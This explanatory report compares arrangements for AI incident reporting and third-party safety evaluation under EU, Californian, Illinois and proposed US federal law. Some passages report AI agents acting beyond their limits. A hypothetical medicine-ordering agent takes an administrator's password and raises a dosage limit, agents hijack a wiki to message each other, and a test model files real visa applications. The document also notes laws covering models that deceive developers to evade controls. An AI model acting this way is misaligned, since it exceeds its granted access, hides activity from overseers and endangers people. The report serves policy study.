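# Using several designated bodies for AI incident reporting and safety evaluation

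## What does it mean to share AI incident reporting or evaluation among several bodies?

AI incident reporting means collecting information about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so that the people who build, use and regulate AI systems can learn from these events and prevent similar ones. AI evaluation means testing an AI system, before release or during use, to learn what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. AI developers do both in-house, and governments increasingly want outside bodies to do them too. A government can approve one body or several. If it approves several, someone has to decide which one handles each report or test.

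A *provider* is an outside body that handles AI incident reporting or safety evaluation. It may be a public agency, a company or a charity, but it is neither the AI developer nor the regulator that approves providers.

### Incidents, evaluations and audits

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke a safety limit. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" to cover both harmful events and near misses, in line with safety research in other fields. Near misses are much more common. In one hospital study the paper cites, 82% of reported events did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

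*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that laws differ on which AI incidents must be reported. The European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents" that have already led to harm, such as a death or irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one has been harmed. The same event can therefore be reportable in California but not under the AI Act.

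Suppose a bank's chatbot sends a customer's payment to the wrong account. Under incident reporting, the bank describes the event to an outside body, which finds two similar reports from other banks and warns everyone who uses the same software. Such reporting depends heavily on people coming forward. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

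An evaluation tries to answer a question about the system. For example, testers might try to get a new model to write working code for a cyberattack and record how often it succeeds. An *audit* checks the developer's conduct, controls or claims against a stated standard, law or promise. If a developer has promised to release no model until its security chief signs off on the test results, the auditor asks for the signed record and checks whether it is dated before the release.

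Evaluation and auditing overlap in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) treats evaluation as one part of an audit, alongside *verification*, which means confirming that a specific claim is true. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes a stricter model from aerospace, where certification requires an independent outside auditor, a traceable process under a standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would occur. A fault in a whole system, for example, requires a test of the whole system. Work described as AI auditing often doesn't meet these conditions. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, nearly two-thirds propose an audit method but do not apply one.

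### Why outside bodies do this work

Developers have an interest in good test results, and this conflict is sharpest for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models (each law sets its own threshold for who counts). Brundage and colleagues describe how the company racing to release a system also judges whether it is too risky to release, and how its safety staff come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outsiders also bring skills that the company may lack. Government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

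A regulator could do the work itself, but most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and AI systems change faster than public agencies usually adapt. Incident reporting is harder still because a regulator can punish the person who reports.

In the 1970s, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for pilots to report close calls. According to General Aviation News (2012), it received no reports because the FAA could take away a pilot's licence. The FAA then asked NASA, a research agency with no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the agency guarantees confidentiality and passes on only *de-identified* records, which omit details that would reveal who filed a report or which organisation it concerns. The system has since received more than two million reports. Independence from the regulator may be necessary for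 candid reporting, but it is clearly not sufficient. Wei and Heim point to a similar NASA-run scheme for US railways, which only 23 of some 800 companies joined.

### The chain of authority

Regulated industries use a chain of authority to establish whether a body is competent, because being outside the company does not guarantee it. The European Union has the most explicit version.

A *standard* is a published document that lists what a competent and impartial assessor must have, such as trained staff and independence from its clients. An accreditor examines a would-be assessor against the standard, and *accreditation* is the accreditor's formal finding that the assessor meets it. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that private bodies do most of the assessing in the EU, while a single national accreditation body in each country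 checks and monitors them. Its four authors work for the German accreditation body. Under *Chapter II Accreditation* of the governing EU regulation, accreditation is a public task even where the state entrusts it to a separate organisation.

European Accreditation's *AFN Project May 2026* (2025) notes that EU product laws do not specify which standard an accreditor must use. Two countries could in principle approve bodies for the same task against different standards. The project includes a directory of preferred standards for each law.

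Accreditation shows that a body is able to do a job. It does not by itself give the body the job. That takes a *designation*, a public authority's decision that a named body may perform a defined task, which the authority can later withdraw. A body that an EU member state designates to assess products before sale is a *notified body*. California law and several US bills use another name, *independent verification organization* (IVO), for a private body that government approves to assess AI systems or developers. At the end of the chain stands the developer, which must open its system and records to the provider. (EU law calls the developer the "provider", which is a regular source of confusion.)

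Each level of this chain can withdraw its approval of the level below. An accreditor can withdraw accreditation. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 36*, a designating authority that has doubts about a notified body must investigate and hear the body's side. If it confirms the doubts, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, and the body then has ten days to tell the developers it serves. If the member state fails to act, *Article 37* lets the European Commission withdraw the designation. A notified body can refuse or withdraw a developer's certificate.

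The developer has no formal power to remove anyone, but where it chooses and pays its own assessor, it can hire a different one next time. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessment to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

Other designs have fewer layers of oversight. Brundage and colleagues want one non-profit "auditor of auditors" to write the standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials, with government giving final approval to the standards. They model it on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. Incident reporting can work without an accreditor, as in the arrangement that the FAA and NASA set up through a memorandum of agreement between the two agencies.

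### Four ways to allocate the work

Imagine a developer, Larkfield, whose model runs an agent that orders medicines for a hospital. The agent finds an administrator's password in a shared file, logs in with it and raises a dosage limit. A pharmacist notices before any patient receives the drug. Although this is a near miss, the hospital has an incident to report because the agent broke a safety limit. Larkfield also wants to release a successor model. The law in this imaginary country requires an outside evaluation of whether the new model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen and whether it could break into a computer network.

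If one body does everything, a national AI safety office receives the hospital's report and also tests the new model. The hospital knows where to send its report, and the staff who read about the stolen password can add a password test to the evaluation the following week. But if they misread the report, nobody else will see it and catch the mistake, and if they already have four models in the queue, Larkfield has to wait.

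*Several bodies can divide the work by sector, territory or type of risk.* The evaluation is easy to divide. A biology laboratory tests for help with pathogens, a security firm tests for network intrusion, and each knows its field better than a general office would. Someone still has to combine the two results and identify what neither covers. The incident is harder to assign because it concerns medicine, computer security and perhaps a second country where Larkfield has its offices. If the hospital reports only to the health body, the security body may never learn about the password.

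Knowing where to report is easier in industries with clear physical boundaries. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel-cycle facilities and research reactors, and a plant operator is unlikely to wonder which one applies. A general-purpose AI model routinely crosses such boundaries. A single intake point could save reporters from having to work out which body is responsible. Wei and Heim describe one such system, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of events as different as environmental damage and railway accidents and forwards each to the responsible agency.

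In one arrangement, the developer chooses among several approved bodies. Suppose the government approves five, each able to do the whole evaluation. The developer, Larkfield, compares their prices and waiting times, and may also compare how strict they are. *Evaluator shopping* means choosing the body likely to give the most favourable finding, or hiring several and publishing only the best result. It matters more under *mutual recognition*, a rule that the other bodies, or other governments, must accept one approved body's finding, because a favourable finding from one lenient body is then enough for all of them.

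The hospital or Larkfield may be the one to choose which body receives the incident report. If a second hospital has the same failure and its report goes to a different body, each body has only one case and neither can see a pattern. A *shared repository*, to which all five bodies send their records in an agreed format, could bring the two reports together.

*An authority assigns work among several bodies.* The same five bodies exist, but Larkfield applies to a public authority, which picks one of them by lot, by rota or by expertise. Larkfield may still pay the fee, but it can no longer reward a lenient evaluator with repeat business. The authority now has to know each body's skills, workload and ties to Larkfield. The hospital's report goes to the authority's intake desk, which can send the second hospital's report to the same body. If that desk is inside the regulator, the fear of reporting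 may return, whichever body reads the report.

A country can combine these arrangements. It might have one body receive incident reports and let developers choose among evaluators, or divide evaluation by type of risk and then assign a body within each type.

### The case for several bodies

The most immediate argument concerns staffing. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations had only a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluation of frontier AI. Among the non-profits, METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20; the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff. Dividing these people among more employers would not increase their number, but a wider list of approved bodies could draw in security firms, accountants and university researchers who would not join a single national office.

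The existing organisations have also specialised. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by AI models, SecureBio on biological risk and Transluce on methods for examining a model's internal workings. One body seems unlikely to match all of them in their specialities soon.

Having several bodies also means that another can take over if one fails. The AI Act relies on this when an authority withdraws a notified body's designation. Sound certificates can then stay valid for nine months, but only if the national authority confirms that the systems they cover pose no risk and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for those systems. The second body has 12 months from the withdrawal to finish its own assessment.

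A broad pool of bodies also allows different methods, which matters because there is no settled way to measure most of the risks. If two bodies test the same model in different ways and reach different conclusions, at least one of them can learn from the disagreement.

The argument for sharing incident reporting is that different groups hold different information about incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had also come from elsewhere. Information about AI failures may be just as scattered among developers, the firms that build on their models, and users.

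Another reason to separate recipients is that a system designed for learning has to reassure the people who report, while one designed for accountability has to be able to penalise them. Wei and Heim find that systems that attempt both are rare, and suggest that a government with both aims may need more than one system.

### The case for one body

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and survived. The crew reported it to United's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its own pilots, but no channel existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA traces the idea of a national reporting system to this failure, which is also a clear argument for keeping complete data in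 one place.

A single evaluator also applies a single standard. Brundage and colleagues report that AI evaluators currently use different scoring rules, test procedures and assumptions about threats, which makes many comparisons between their findings difficult or meaningless. If one body tests every model, readers can compare developers' results, and developers can't turn to a more lenient evaluator. However, an error in that body's method will affect every result.

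Responsibility is also clearer with a single body. If the national office received the hospital's report and did nothing, everyone knows whom to ask. With five bodies and an intake desk, each can assume that another is handling the report. Brundage and colleagues see the same risk of diluted accountability when an audit team is drawn from several organisations. They propose that a lead auditor coordinate the specialists and answer for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and final report.

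## Who may evaluate AI systems under the laws passed and proposed so far?

Most of the laws and bills so far allow several evaluators and let the developer pick one. They differ on whether a public authority must first approve an evaluator and whether a developer must hire one. California has passed a law to approve evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor but keeps no list of approved auditors. A bill in the US Congress would require both a licence and regular assessments, though only for the very largest companies.

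### California's scheme for approving verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026, according to Fox-Sowell's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One of them, SB 813 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), creates the state's scheme for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate the IVOs, and any company, partnership, university, non-profit or individual can apply. The law sets no minimum or maximum number of IVOs.

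The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules. The law gives no date for the first designation.

An applicant must show its qualifications, address the agency's criteria and supply documents that let the agency check its claims. It must also state which benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use. Because each IVO proposes its own methods, two IVOs with the same designation could test the same model quite differently.

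The agency decides the designation criteria, but the law lists four things it must at least consider:

- whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable metrics and methods;
- whether its staff have enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest;
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses, which means that it does not depend on that company for its operations or management and reaches its conclusions free of the company's control.

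The company being assessed may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates. The IVO may not accept terms that make the payment or its size depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but not the prospect of repeat business.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that reasonably calls into question the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence.

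An IVO reports to the agency and the Legislature every year, starting 12 months after its designation. The report summarises its standards and methods and discloses changes in its governance, its funding or the information in its application. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why, and must keep the redacted information for five years. It does not have to report how many developers it assessed or how many did well, so the agency could not identify a lenient IVO from these reports alone.

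Another clause is meant to prevent duplicate audits. Where practicable, the agency should accept a report or audit prepared for a substantially similar requirement, as long as it also meets California's own. This looks like a limited form of mutual recognition. However, the clause comes from amendments that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its July analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026). At that time, the same section still provided for audit standards. The final section regulates only the IVOs themselves, so it is unclear what an outside audit would count towards.

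No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under a standard identified through the scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a patient sued Larkfield, the imaginary developer from the hospital example, over a wrong dose, Larkfield could show the court its audit, and the patient could argue that the auditor missed the fault.

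### How SB 813 lost most of its original powers

A much bolder early version of the bill, analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

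In the committee's example, a company buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer, and the certifier would at worst lose its designation.

The committee also warned that several certifiers competing for business could lower their standards to attract clients, in a "race to the bottom". The bill provided little supervision, because each applicant would audit its own independence and the Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan. The Attorney General also had to designate at least one organisation. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a few organisations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

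In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the evidence showed otherwise. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed the immunity, had pointed out that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. The final law is close to their position.

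CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that successive versions of the bill dropped the liability provisions and moved the Attorney General's role to a state commission. By June 2026 the bill proposed a seven-member commission that would write two tiers of standards. A "minimum compliance standard" would have covered what state law requires, and an "advanced safety standard" would have covered systems that go substantially beyond the legal minimum and follow emerging best practice. IVOs would have specialised in the advanced tier, and the Assembly committee described them as "effectively super-auditors". Under this version, two IVOs assessing the same kind of system would at least have used the same published standard.

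Amendments on 24 August 2026 removed the commission and both tiers. The Government Operations Agency must instead convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. As a result, California will approve IVOs without having its own standard for them to apply.

### The dispute over approving verifiers first

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the commission. It argued that seven people could not have the expertise to judge audit methods for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, whereas established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would go through the state's normal rule-making process, with public comment and judicial review. The August amendments largely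 met these objections by removing the commission.

They also removed what some supporters liked best. The Alliance for Secure AI had argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, and that a standing body could keep them current. It also argued that no reliable standards exist for who is qualified to test advanced AI, and that a designation scheme would start to create them. This second argument still applies to the final law.

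The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) opposed even the reduced bill. The Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, made four main objections:

- The state should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before it approves organisations to do the verifying.
- An applicant needs no minimum experience, no accreditation and no independent validation of its methods, so the quality of IVOs could vary widely.
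- International committees are already writing AI standards, and California's criteria could diverge from them.
- The law does not explain who "identifies" a standard for use in court, and companies may feel they have to buy an audit to protect themselves, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

It would rather see companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI run risk management programmes and impact assessments of their own.

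The objection about qualifications is the most convincing. The law lists factors for the agency to consider but sets no threshold for any of them, and it omits the accreditation step the EU normally uses to establish competence. The agency could still add one when it writes its rules.

The claim that the scheme is premature is weaker. The Chamber of Commerce, the trade group TechNet and two other industry groups had written to oppose AB 1405, the companion bill, partly because AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacked credentials and standards of conduct. But if a state can't require audits until it has qualified auditors, and can't approve auditors until it requires audits, it can never do either. The Assembly committee concluded from the groups' letter that the main obstacle to compulsory AI audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them.

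Designation by one state cannot prevent conflicts with other states' schemes. Ohio is considering a separate IVO bill, HB 628, and Connecticut has a pilot programme under its SB 5. Each state could end up with its own list of approved bodies and its own idea of best practice, and TechNet warned in its letter on SB 813 that some of these might be technically incompatible.

### California's register of auditors

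Under the text of California's AB 1405 published by CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that tests Larkfield's model for dangerous biological knowledge at the company's own request would therefore probably not need to register.

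Registration is easier to get than designation as an IVO. An auditor pays a fee, lists any accreditations it holds, describes its services and supplies an operating procedure that names the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The law does not provide for an examination, and it requires the agency to state that registration is not an endorsement.

The stricter rules apply once the auditor starts work. It cannot audit a company if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it cannot audit a system it helped design or run. It cannot assign anyone to the audit who worked for the company on the same subject in the previous 12 months. Individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the law would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards,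 but the final law dropped this ban.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access or evidence. This matters when a company can choose among several auditors, because a favourable report may reflect a narrow audit. But the auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General.

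AB 1405 treats accountants separately. A licensed accountant or accounting firm that follows its profession's rules on independence and attestation automatically satisfies AB 1405's independence rules. It also satisfies the rules on the report's contents if its report covers the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates and reports back. Two supervisors will therefore oversee firms that sell the same kind of audit. Accountants' long-established independence rules don't ensure that they know how to test an AI model, though they can hire specialists to do it.

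The register has little to regulate for now because California has no independent audit requirement for AI. The Assembly committee noted in July 2026 that several attempts to enact one had failed. An early version of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year, but the enacted law does not. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

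### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois made audits compulsory without first setting up a scheme to approve auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going significantly further than the California and New York laws on frontier AI. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

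Each year, the developer hires an independent third party to check whether it has substantially complied with the law. The Assembly committee's analysis lists what the auditor must report, including:

- any material deviations and the reasons for them;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the audit method and the information reviewed;
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
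- the lead auditor's signature.

The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules, but frontier AI has far fewer established standards, as California's industry groups complained. Two Illinois auditors could both claim to meet the requirement after doing very different amounts of work, and no state body vets auditors beforehand. The audit also mainly checks compliance, so a developer that writes a weak safety plan within the law's limits and follows it could get a clean report.

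### Federal licensing

The first proposal in Congress for national licensing was the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, and that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

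The draft made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that works on AI testing and standards, responsible for licensing IVOs. CAISI would have set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, received their results and had the power to suspend or revoke their licences. Every large frontier developer would have had to retain a licensed IVO twice a year to check its compliance and judge whether its safety measures were adequate.

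On 23 July 2026 the same sponsors introduced the audit provisions as part of a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Licensing survives in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but for fewer companies. The bill creates two groups of developers, measured over the previous 36 months:

- A *large* frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety framework. The auditor needs demonstrated competence but no licence.
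- A *very large* frontier developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It needs the annual audit too, and must also retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences instead of CAISI. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering their proposed methods, their staff's technical qualifications and any subcontractors. The IVO could give specialised work to subcontractors but would remain responsible for the whole assessment, much like the lead auditor that Brundage and colleagues propose.

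The IVO decides how often to report, but must do so at least every six months. Each report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot hold back a bad result. The developer then has 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether they are adequate. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

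The IVO has to judge whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgement is so broad that two competent IVOs could easily reach different answers. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, but the bill has no rule for deciding between the two if they conflict.

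The FRONTIER Act gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. An IVO loses its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer failed to act. But the bill also limits lawsuits against IVOs, whereas the early California bill shielded developers. People harmed by a catastrophic failure could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

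A very large developer's duty to retain an IVO would start no earlier than one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so the duty would never start if no IVO qualified. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, welcomed this bill as a route to a competitive market of verifiers.

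If Congress passes the federal bill, it could end the Illinois audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting, and names the Illinois law among its targets. SB 813 seems less likely to be blocked because it imposes no duties on developers. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the federal bill since its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced.

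### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called for mandatory third-party testing of powerful models in a June 2026 essay. The essay, which the Assembly committee quotes, proposes testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.

A policy framework that the company released alongside the essay would require developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models and publish a review stating where it disagrees with the developer. It could generally publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review, as long as it protected confidential information. The framework also suggests exploring a licensing system, and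 paying evaluators from government or pooled funds so that none depends on a single developer. Few other proposals deal so directly with the problem of developers paying their own evaluators.

Under the framework, an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and the people conducting the review could not have major conflicts of interest. The framework also calls for published standards for evaluators and funding to help new organisations enter the field. However, until a licensing system existed, the government would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator repeatedly missed serious problems.

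### The European Union's two systems

The EU's AI Act requires more thorough checks of evaluators than any US law does, but it requires outside assessment for only some systems. Under Article 43, developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own compliance. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition. Their developers must use a notified body unless they have fully applied harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to meet the law. AI inside products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices, is assessed under the existing procedure for that product.

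A member state can designate any number of notified bodies. It notifies the European Commission and the other member states of each one, and they have two weeks to object if the body holds an accreditation certificate, or two months if it does not. Article 31 bars a notified body from designing, selling or using the systems it assesses and from consulting for their developers. The developer may choose any notified body, including one in another country, and pays for the assessment. However, a public authority assesses biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use.

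The Act also has safeguards against developers shopping for a lenient assessor. Annex VII requires a developer to declare in writing that it has not filed the same application with another notified body. Article 45 requires each body to tell the others about certificates it has refused, suspended or withdrawn. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act have no similar rules, although the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would see every IVO's report.

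Article 38 requires the Commission to set up a coordination group to keep the bodies consistent, and national authorities must ensure that the bodies they designate take part. The article gives the group no power to overrule a member or settle a disagreement.

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office, rather than a notified body, may evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It may do so when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission may appoint experts to do the work, including members of a scientific panel that advises it. These experts must be independent of AI developers, and the developer has no say in choosing them. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code.

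The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for the main duties on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties to no later than December 2027 for biometric and other stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

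### The arrangements compared

| Law or proposal | Who approves evaluators | How many | Who chooses | Who pays | Is use compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | No limit | Developer | Developer, at market rates | No |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Same agency registers auditors | No limit | Developer | Developer | Only if another state law requires an audit |
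| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Nobody | No limit | Developer | Developer | Yes, yearly from 2028, above $500 million revenue |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI licenses IVOs | No limit | Developer | Developer | Yes, twice a year for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Nobody | No limit | Developer | Developer | Yes, yearly |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Under Secretary of Commerce licenses IVOs | No limit | Developer | Developer | Yes, reports at least every six months, plus the yearly audit |
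| Anthropic's June 2026 framework (proposal) | Nobody at first; licensing to be explored | At least one per developer | Developer | Government or pooled funds suggested | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (enacted) | Member states designate notified bodies | No limit | Developer, with an exception for police and migration uses | Developer | For some systems only |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enacted) | Commission appoints experts | As needed | Commission | Commission | When the Commission decides to evaluate |

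## Who receives reports of AI incidents now?

Under the reporting laws of California, New York and the European Union, AI developers send incident reports to a public agency. Developers cannot choose which agency receives a report, though they can often choose their evaluator. A developer may have to report a single event to several agencies, each with its own deadline and criteria for what must be reported. The White House added a federal reporting channel in October 2026, and industry groups have set up or proposed voluntary ones.

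### State laws

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. Brookings gives the deadline as 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. O'Melveny, another law firm, puts the penalty for a large developer that breaks the law at up to $1 million per violation.

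Few types of incident trigger a report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the triggers include only events outside an evaluation, such as death, physical injury or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model.

Very little of this becomes public. CalMatters (2025) says that nobody can obtain the reports through a records request. The state shares them with the governor and legislators, but those copies may leave out what companies call trade secrets. From 2027 the office will produce a yearly report on the incidents, and *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* describes this report as anonymised and aggregated. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office therefore gets regular information about models that the public can't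 use, but most of it is forecasts of risk.

SB 53 also lets the office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's, according to the copy of the statute published by Counsel Stack. A developer could then comply with the federal version instead. This could spare developers a duplicate report, but California might not learn of the incident, because the federal version doesn't have to require reports to the state.

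New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which The Paypers describes as a similar law, takes effect on the same day. If a developer discovers an incident on a Monday and both New York's and California's laws cover it, the report could be due in New York by Thursday and in California 12 days later.

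### The European Union

The European Commission (2025) distinguishes two reporting channels under the AI Act in its draft guidance. One is Article 73, which requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that police product safety in each country. Developers have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 days after a death, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement.

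Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers report incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers sets deadlines of five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

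Suppose the medicine-ordering agent from the hospital example killed a patient. If the agent counted as a high-risk system, the company that built it would report the death to a national authority. If the underlying model had systemic risk, its developer would also report the death to the AI Office.

The Commission has published a template for reports to the AI Office, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

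An early filing shows how little the public may learn about incident reports. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed receiving a report but would not give the date, although the legal test is whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so neither of the code's fixed deadlines clearly applied.

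### The federal process

In October 2026 Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of the applications.

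Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the case prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. The administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence". On 9 October the force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm.

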